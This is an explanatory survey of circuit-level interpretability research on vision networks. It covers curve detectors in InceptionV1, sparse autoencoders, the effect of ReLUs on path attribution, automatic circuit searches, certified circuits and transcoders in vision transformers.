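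The thread also described circuits more complex than the curve detectors. One detects dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other before later neurons combine them. A car detector receives input from window detectors at the top and wheel detectors at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, an early example of superposition. The team also tested circuits by editing them. When they removed a neuron for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

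The claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks had the weakest support, and *Zoom In* calls its evidence anecdotal. The researchers had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as InceptionV1, and also in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. To show that the circuits were similar too, they would have to match features across several layers of many networks and find the same structure in the weights between those features.

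*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) provides some evidence of this kind from a very different architecture. It traces a feature for upper-half curves in a transformer that processes images. Colour-contrast features combine into a line detector, line detectors combine into a curve detector, and lines and curves combine into a more complex curve detector. These steps closely resemble those in InceptionV1. This is one circuit in one more model, so it makes the claim more plausible for simple visual features but provides little evidence about features such as dog heads.

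### Curve detectors that aren't single neurons

The ten neurons don't cover all orientations equally well. When Cammarata and colleagues plotted the neurons' responses around a circle, they found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. They noted that the layer also has "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations and help fill the gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to this puzzle with sparse autoencoders, which weren't used on networks like this when the thread began. Gorton sampled activity from ten positions in each training image, favouring positions with strong activity because most of an image is background. The autoencoder for mixed3b found features that closely matched the known curve neurons. It also found curve features for several orientations to which no single neuron responds.

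One double curve neuron split mainly into three features, one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. The third feature became weaker and the other two stronger, as expected if the two curves were separate features sharing a neuron. Gorton presents these as selected examples from an early study and doesn't measure how common they are.

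So a catalogue of neurons can describe each curve detector it lists correctly and still miss others. In a circuit diagram, connections to a missing detector would appear as unexplained weights to neurons that mainly do something else.

### Features spread across branches

Gorton trained the mixed3b autoencoder only on the branch with 5×5 filters, where earlier work had found most of the curve detectors, to save computation. This seemed reasonable, since one might expect a network with limited space to put each feature in the branch whose filter size suits it best.

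A later experiment on all the branches together showed this assumption was wrong. In an appendix, Gorton reports that no feature in mixed3b lies entirely on the 5×5 branch. The most specialised has about 80 percent of its positive weight there, and others have almost none. Curve detectors are among the features most concentrated on this branch, so the features already found remain valid. But an autoencoder trained on one branch will miss features that are visible only when neurons from several branches are combined.

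Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on five whole layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. In most of these layers, the features concentrated on the 5×5 branch respond to animals, such as animals facing left or right in mixed4b. In mixed4d, colour features are concentrated on a 1×1 branch, which makes sense because a filter can detect colour at a single position.

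The same results show that the specialisation is incomplete. Features for animal parts in mixed4d have about 40 to 60 percent of their weight on the 5×5 branch. That is a lot for one branch, and Bozoukov reasonably counts it as specialisation, but anyone who traced a circuit through the 5×5 filters alone would miss much of what these features receive from the previous layer.

### One continuous curve

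Adding the missing detectors also raises the question of how many there should be. Orientation is continuous, so a dictionary could have 10 curve features, or 20, or 100, with smaller and smaller differences between them.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use a tool that groups directions into blocks. Only a few blocks are active at a time, like single directions in a sparse autoencoder, but activity can vary freely within each active block. They found that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 all read from a single continuous manifold of curves.

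A circle gives a simplified picture of how this could work. Let a curve with orientation θ produce the activity (cos θ, sin θ). A neuron for orientation φ can take the dot product with (cos φ, sin φ), which is

cos(θ − φ)

With a threshold of 0.8, the neuron is active for curves within about 37 degrees of φ. Choosing another φ gives another curve detector on the same circle. In this picture, Gorton's additional features are further samples of the quantity that the ten neurons already sampled. The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku have a similar structure.

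Fel and colleagues tested the tool on artificial data made by adding together circles, spheres and other known shapes. The block methods recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variance in each shape's contribution. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, which split the shapes among many features, recovered about 53 percent. The data had exactly the structure that the block methods assume, so the test shows that they work when the assumption holds, but not whether it holds for most features in a vision network. Curves are a favourable case because their orientation varies smoothly.

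## Why the transformer method does not carry over directly to convolutional networks

Researchers read most of InceptionV1's curve-detector circuit from the weights between neighbouring layers. In language models, they can also split a logit into contributions from components all over the network, and swap activity between prompts that differ in one word. Splitting the logit depends on the transformer's architecture, in which components add their outputs together. Swapping activity requires closely matched inputs, which are easy to write as prompts but hard to produce as photographs.

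Both the architecture and the inputs of a convolutional image classifier make the method difficult to apply. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much like tokens. It keeps the additive architecture, so only its inputs cause difficulty. Comparing the two kinds of network helps to separate the difficulties caused by convolution from those caused by images.

### Where the nonlinearity comes

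Components in a transformer change the residual stream only by adding to it. With attention patterns and normalisation frozen, an early component's output reaches the logits directly, and in a model without MLPs every path from input to logits is a product of matrices. Elhage and colleagues point out that this linear structure is very unusual. Even ResNets, the most similar architecture in wide use, apply a nonlinearity to the stream or wherever a layer reads from it.

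| Network | What happens to a layer's output | Where the nonlinearity comes |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | It adds to the residual stream | Inside the heads and MLPs |
| InceptionV1 | Parallel branches join side by side and replace the previous layer's channels | ReLU after each convolution, with pooling between some layers |
| ResNet-18 | It adds to the block's input | ReLU on the sum |
| Pre-activation ResNet | It adds to the block's input | ReLU each time a block reads the sum |

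Each layer of InceptionV1 replaces the output of the one before, so a curve detector can affect the logit for "car" only through the ReLUs of every later layer. It therefore has no direct contribution to measure. Concatenation, which joins branches side by side, does not cause this problem, because the next filter takes a weighted sum over all the channels.

ResNet-18 has a residual stream, but each block adds its output to its input and then applies a ReLU to the sum (Longon, 2024, *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*). Suppose a channel in the stream has the value 3 and a block adds −5. The sum is −2, which the ReLU changes to 0. If the next block adds 5, the channel has the value 5, whereas a plain sum would give 3. The stream therefore no longer equals the sum of the blocks' outputs. At three points, ResNet-18 also halves the grid's height and width and doubles the number of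 channels, so the stream has to pass through an extra convolution before the addition.

Pre-activation ResNets move the ReLU to the start of each block, which keeps the residual stream a plain sum. But the ReLU then comes between one block's output weights and the next block's input weights, so multiplying the two sets of weights does not give a fixed connection between the blocks. The same multiplication does give a fixed connection between components in a transformer, because the weights that read the stream come before the nonlinearity.

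Convolutional networks are simpler than transformers in one respect. Many use batch normalisation, which rescales every image in the same way once training is over. Elhage and colleagues note that the neighbouring weights can absorb this rescaling completely, which isn't true of the normalisation in transformers.

### The same path in two images

A small invented example shows how a ReLU can change a path's contribution. An early layer has two channels, u for wheels and v for shadows. Two channels in the next layer combine them, and the logit for "car" is a weighted sum of the results (ignoring positions):

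p = ReLU(2u − v)

q = ReLU(u + v)

logit(car) = 3p + q

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels (u) | 2 | 2 |
| Shadows (v) | 1 | 5 |
| p | 3 | 0 |
| q | 3 | 7 |
| Logit of "car" | 12 | 7 |
| Contribution of wheels through p | +12 | 0 |
| Contribution of wheels through q | +2 | +2 |
| Contribution of shadows through p | −3 | 0 |
| Contribution of shadows through q | +1 | +5 |

The wheel channel's activity and the weights are the same in both images. Yet the channel's path through p contributes 12 in image A and nothing in image B, where 2u − v is −1 and the ReLU outputs zero. Without the ReLU, the path would contribute 12 in both images, and the logit in image B would be 4. Multiplying out the weights once for all images therefore gives the wrong result for image B.

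### Freezing the choices for one image

Researchers can respond by explaining one image at a time and holding each ReLU in the state it has on that image. For image B, that means fixing p at zero and letting u + v pass through q unchanged. The rest of the network is then linear, so its output is a sum of contributions from separate paths, each calculated by multiplying the weights along the path. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, also becomes linear if researchers fix which value it keeps.

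Attribution graphs for language models use the same technique. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends these graphs to Gemma-3-4B, a transformer that accepts images as well as text, and describes the frozen model as locally linear around a given input. A convolutional network can also be locally linear in this sense, so its ReLUs don't rule out an exact account of how it processes a single image.

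However, the frozen account can be misleading because it doesn't explain the choices it freezes. In image B, it gives the shadow channel a contribution of +5, but removing the shadow would give p = 4 and q = 2 and raise the logit from 7 to 14. The shadow lowers the logit by keeping p switched off, and the contributions don't include that effect.

Researchers had the same problem with the features that stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from declining to answer. The same remedy works here, which is to trace the inputs to the inactive unit separately. This gives +4 from the wheels and −5 from the shadow. Tracing them is easy for one ReLU, but an early block of ResNet-18 has 64 channels on a 56 × 56 grid, so its output has 200,704 ReLUs, each either active or inactive for a given image.

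Freezing attention patterns leaves a similar gap in explanations of transformers. A convolution always reads from the same neighbouring positions, so it has no attention pattern to explain. In principle, a transcoder could imitate a convolution together with its ReLU, as it does an MLP, but none of the studies of convolutional networks described below tried this.

### Mixed channels and repeated positions

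A ReLU acts on each channel separately, which makes channels natural units in a convolutional network. The residual stream of a transformer has no such preferred directions. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate it, along with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour.

Longon used this to follow individual channels through ResNet-18. For each channel and block, Longon generated one image that strongly activates the channel in the block's input and another that strongly activates the block's own contribution to the channel, then measured the summed output for both:

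mix ratio = (output for the input's preferred image) / (output for the block's preferred image)

A high ratio means that the old feature passes through the block, and a low ratio means that the block overwrites it. If the ratio is near 1, the channel responds to both the old feature and the new one. Blocks that shrink the grid mostly overwrote their input. The other blocks varied more, except the last, which overwrote all its channels. In blocks where the ratio varied substantially between channels, the channels that kept their old feature had smaller weights inside the block.

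Some of the mixed channels seemed to combine a small version of a pattern from the input with a larger version from the block, which would help the network recognise objects at different sizes. Longon calls this evidence preliminary and expects some false positives from the criteria. It is less clear how the network erases a feature. Negative outputs from the block could erase it, but they were also common in channels that kept their old feature.

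Channels can also respond to unrelated things. One InceptionV1 neuron, for example, responds to both cat faces and cars. Convolution doesn't cause this mixing. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes neurons in vision transformers as more mixed than those in convolutional networks. Sparse autoencoders can separate features in both.

Position is a greater problem. A filter uses the same weights everywhere, so a single channel may respond to a car's two wheels and a clock in the same photograph, and setting that channel to zero removes all three responses. Language models also use the same weights at every position, but most prompts that researchers study have only a few tokens. An image of 224 × 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels has 196 positions and therefore 38,416 ordered pairs.

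The residual replacement study therefore averages each feature over all patches before it draws a circuit, which made the calculation about 200 times as fast. But the resulting diagram doesn't show where anything is in the image. A car with its wheels above its windows would produce the same diagram as a normal car. The study used only transformers, so this difficulty comes from the images rather than from convolution.

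Image features are also harder to label. Yang and colleagues could read the words that activated a feature in Gemma, but the 256 image tokens meant little on their own. They used heat maps of the vision encoder's attention to show which parts of the picture each token drew on.

### Taking the zebra out of the photograph

Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" in a sentence changes only that name. A zebra in a photograph covers many patches and parts of others, and it has no equivalent of the same length. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, therefore use pairs of images. To make each pair, one program finds the outline of the object and another fills the gap with plausible background, which is called inpainting. The original photograph is the clean input, and the version without the zebra is the corrupted one.

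Inpainting makes activation patching possible, but the two images differ in whether a zebra is present, whereas the text prompts differ in which landmark they name. A component that responds to any animal will also activate differently on the two images, so patching can't distinguish it from one that responds specifically to zebras.

The background is nearly the same in both images, so the method misses any component that depends on it. Żukowska and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the circuit then reflects the object and not its surroundings. But if a classifier recognises zebras partly by the grassland behind them, the circuit will leave out its use of the grassland.

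Cleaner pairs exist for some questions. To study how a model reads text in images, the same researchers compared a photograph with a copy that had a word printed on it. Many studies of convolutional networks avoid the problem by setting channels to zero. Zero is a normal value for a channel after a ReLU, but setting hundreds of channels to zero at once may create a state that no photograph would produce.

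### Automatic searches in convolutional networks

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, score the connection from channel m to channel n in the next layer as

score = |aₘ| · ∂‖aₙ‖/∂aₘ

averaged over a set of images, where aₘ and aₙ are the channels' activities and ‖aₙ‖ is the overall size of the second. The score is high if m is active and a small change in it has a large effect on n. This resembles attribution patching with zero as the corrupted activity, so it doesn't need an inpainted image. The algorithm keeps a fixed number of channels per layer and goes back and forth through the layers, reselecting those most strongly connected to the channels it has kept, until the selection stops changing.

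In InceptionV1, 100 photographs of cars were enough for the method to recover all four channels in a part of the car circuit found by hand in earlier research. It also found other channels that respond to cars. The researchers then built a stricter test.

Researchers made a dataset called CatFish by placing pictures from two categories side by side, such as a tabby cat and a pair of pyjamas, and fine-tuned InceptionV1 to name the combination. They then found a circuit for each single category and blocked the signals between each circuit's first two layers. With the sports-car circuit blocked, the network still recognised the loafer in a picture of a sports car and a loafer but not the car, and was about equally likely to choose any of the classes that include a loafer.

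Blocking channels chosen for their high activity had a smaller effect, and blocking those with the largest weights had almost none. The second result is surprising because large weights had led earlier researchers to the car circuit. But those researchers had also looked at pictures of what each neuron detects, and a large weight doesn't show how much the network uses a connection on a given set of images.

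Rajaram and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, a model that matches images with text (apparently in a version with a ResNet image encoder). They used it to classify traffic lights as red or green when the name of the other colour was printed on the picture, and it was right only 3 percent of the time. Removing the circuit for reading text, which involved 6 percent of the edges in one layer, raised its accuracy to 87 percent. This is good causal evidence for the circuit, but it comes from one narrow task with about 100 test images.

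A single circuit for a set of images can hide differences between them. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) instead looks for many small circuits for one image, such as those for the sky, flags and clock in a photograph of a scoreboard. The method starts from unusually active channels and works from layer to layer. It links two channels only if setting the earlier one to zero reduces activity in the later one and the two share many of the images that activate them most. The main tests used four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, VGG-19 and MobileNetV3), and the paper also applies the method to vision transformers.

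In ResNet-50, setting the circuits' channels to zero lowered the average logit for 100 images from 17.2 to 6.4. Removing the same number of channels outside the circuits lowered it only to 16.1, and removing random ones lowered it to 15.7. The effect was weaker in MobileNetV3, where removing the circuits' channels lowered the logit from 17.3 to 13.0 and removing random ones lowered it to 15.0. Random channels are a weak baseline, because the circuits start from some of the most active channels in the network.

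The rules for connecting channels also limit what these circuits can explain. Negative effects count as zero, so the method would miss the inhibition that helps InceptionV1's curve detectors ignore curves of the opposite orientation. The requirement for shared images favours chains where one concept becomes more specific, such as blue tones leading to blue scales, and may miss connections that combine different parts, such as windows and wheels forming a car. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that one concept may be split across several circuits, especially when the threshold for a connection is strict.

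These searches all start from images or concepts that the researchers choose. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) start from the output instead and extract the connections relevant to each category in convolutional networks such as AlexNet.

### Circuits that change with the photographs

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Circuits* that a circuit for a concept such as crocodiles often depends heavily on which photographs the researchers used, though it shouldn't, and that changing a few examples can change the circuit unpredictably. They tested a remedy on ResNet-50, ResNet-101, a vision transformer and GPT-2 small.

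Their method makes 1,000 random subsets of the images by dropping each image with probability d, and runs an existing search on each subset. It keeps a channel only if the search would select it in more than a share τ of such subsets. With high confidence, the decision to keep a channel then stays the same for any r changes to the original images, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log d⌋

and a change means adding, removing or replacing one image. For their main vision results, d was 0.6 and τ was 0.95. That gives log 0.55 / log 0.6, or about 1.17, which rounds down to 1. So the guarantee covers a change to a single image, although other settings can cover many more.

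In ResNet-101, the certified circuits classified 95 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly with 34 percent of the channels, while circuits from the ordinary search reached 83 percent with 70 percent. For the class "digital watch", the certified circuit kept channels for watch faces and dropped ones for hands and wrists.

But the full network scored only 78 percent. On ImageNet-A, a set of especially difficult photographs, it scored 7 percent, while the certified circuits scored 94 percent. A circuit that does so much better than its network can't faithfully describe how the network processes those photographs. The test runs each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100 percent. If the network uses wrists to recognise watches, a faithful circuit should include them, even if a good watch detector would not.

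Anani and colleagues still make a strong case that an ordinary search selects some channels because of the particular photographs used. Convolution doesn't seem to be the cause, since their method also removed unstable parts from circuits in GPT-2. On the name-choosing task, their method matched the accuracy of the EAP-IG search with 58 percent fewer edges.

### Networks altered to mislead

Researchers usually interpret a vision circuit by looking at images that strongly activate its channels. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) fine-tuned AlexNet and ResNet-50 so that different images strongly activated the channels, while accuracy stayed almost the same.

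Their first attack, on a late layer of AlexNet, changed both the photographs and the generated images that most activate each channel. Nearly all the generated images became versions of the same pattern, while accuracy fell only from 56.5 to 56.0 percent. The channels still ranked ordinary images in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.75, so their behaviour had changed much less than the images that most activated them. Anyone who labelled the channels by those images would have been misled. The circuit also changed less than the images did. In the researchers' example, at least half the channels displayed in each earlier layer were the same as before.

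Nanfack and colleagues therefore designed a second attack against the circuit. It preserved the picture for the final channel but lowered the scores of the connections that had ranked highest. The resulting diagram had little overlap with the original but looked just as plausible. The attack worked less well on several circuits at once. They conclude that explanations based on visual circuits are neither unique nor stable.

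The second attack is weaker evidence against the search method than it may seem, because fine-tuning changed the weights and the new diagram could accurately describe the altered network. If so, equally accurate networks can compute similar channels in different ways, which is evidence against the idea that every network learns the same circuits. The attacks were also deliberate, so they don't show that ordinary training produces misleading pictures.

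### Sparse circuits in vision transformers

Żukowska and colleagues' method, Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), follows ACDC in removing one edge at a time. They apply it to a standard vision transformer, ViT-B, and to OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. To reduce the number of edges, they give all the heads in an attention layer a single shared input node. The circuit can therefore show which earlier components feed an attention layer, but not which of its heads use the information.

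The circuits for ViT-B gave almost perfect accuracy on their own classes with less than 10 percent of the edges. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy, and EAP did little better than removing edges at random. Related classes, such as two breeds of corgi, shared more edges than unrelated ones.

The gradient methods' poor result is surprising because EAP-IG did better than exact patching on most language models in the MIB benchmark. Noisy gradients may be part of the reason. When the residual replacement study corrected for this noise in vision transformers, the average faithfulness of its feature circuits rose from 74 to 94 percent in one model and from 52 to 82 percent in CLIP.

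As with the certified circuits, accuracy on one class is a lenient test, because a circuit that always gives the same answer can pass it. Żukowska and colleagues also report that a model restricted to two classes' circuits can tell those classes apart, which such a circuit couldn't do. Different samples of images from the same class gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means identical circuits. The researchers attribute this to redundancy in the model, but the searches may also be picking up chance features of each sample.

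The most direct evidence comes from changing the model's behaviour. In OpenCLIP, a large printed word caused the intended mistake on 39.1 percent of images. Suppressing the word's effect on the components in its circuit cut this to 2.8 percent, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 percent. For text in a border around the image, accuracy fell further, from 57.1 to 49.9 percent. Random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect.

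### Replacing the MLPs in a vision transformer

Cross-layer transcoders have had mixed results on images. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained them on two versions of CLIP. Besides the patches, these models have a summary token that gathers information from the patches and provides the final description of the image. The table gives percentage accuracy for ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers and uses 32 × 32-pixel patches. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 are image sets with 100 classes each.

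| MLPs replaced | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 80.4 |
| All layers, summary token only | 61.7 | 80.9 |
| Last two layers, all tokens | 61.2 | 80.6 |
| Last nine layers, all tokens | 54.8 | 75.4 |
| All layers, all tokens | 51.1 | 68.9 |

Replacing only the summary token's MLP outputs is a much easier test, because the original MLPs still process every patch. When the transcoder processed the patches too, small errors built up from layer to layer. On CIFAR-100, it reproduced about 91 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs, averaged over layers, but the model's accuracy still fell by more than 10 percentage points. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, did about as badly, so writing across layers isn't the main cause of the drop.

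Patch size seems to matter. With a different rule for limiting the number of active features, accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell by 8.8 points for ViT-B/32 but only 1.2 points for ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that a larger patch puts more information into each token, which makes the token harder to imitate. The choice of rule also matters, since another one reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy from 84.3 to 70.8 percent.

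### Convolution or images?

ViT-B/32 has a transformer's residual stream, so a ReLU on the stream can't explain the transcoder's losses. Images may make the task harder, but replacement models for language also lose accuracy, and nobody has measured the two losses on a common scale. Vi-CD shows that researchers can still find sparse circuits of edges when the inputs are images, if they can construct suitable pairs. The text-reading circuits suggest the same, since removing or suppressing them protected CLIP models in two studies with different search methods.

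The effect of convolution itself is less certain, because none of these studies ran the same edge-by-edge search on a convolutional network and a comparable transformer. A pre-activation ResNet would make a good test case because it uses convolutions but keeps the residual stream as a plain sum. Comparing it with ResNet-18 could show how much the ReLU that ResNet-18 applies to the stream matters.

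In convolutional networks, researchers can already ablate channels, measure influence between neighbouring layers, separate mixed channels with sparse autoencoders, and trace one image with the ReLUs and pooling choices held fixed. But unlike in transformers, they cannot calculate an early component's direct effect on the output, or a fixed connection across several layers, without accounting for the ReLUs in between.

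The survey by Barez and colleagues lists extending the method beyond transformers among the field's open problems. There are still few large-scale studies of modern convolutional networks, and the newest convolutional architecture in the work described here, MobileNetV3, dates from 2019.
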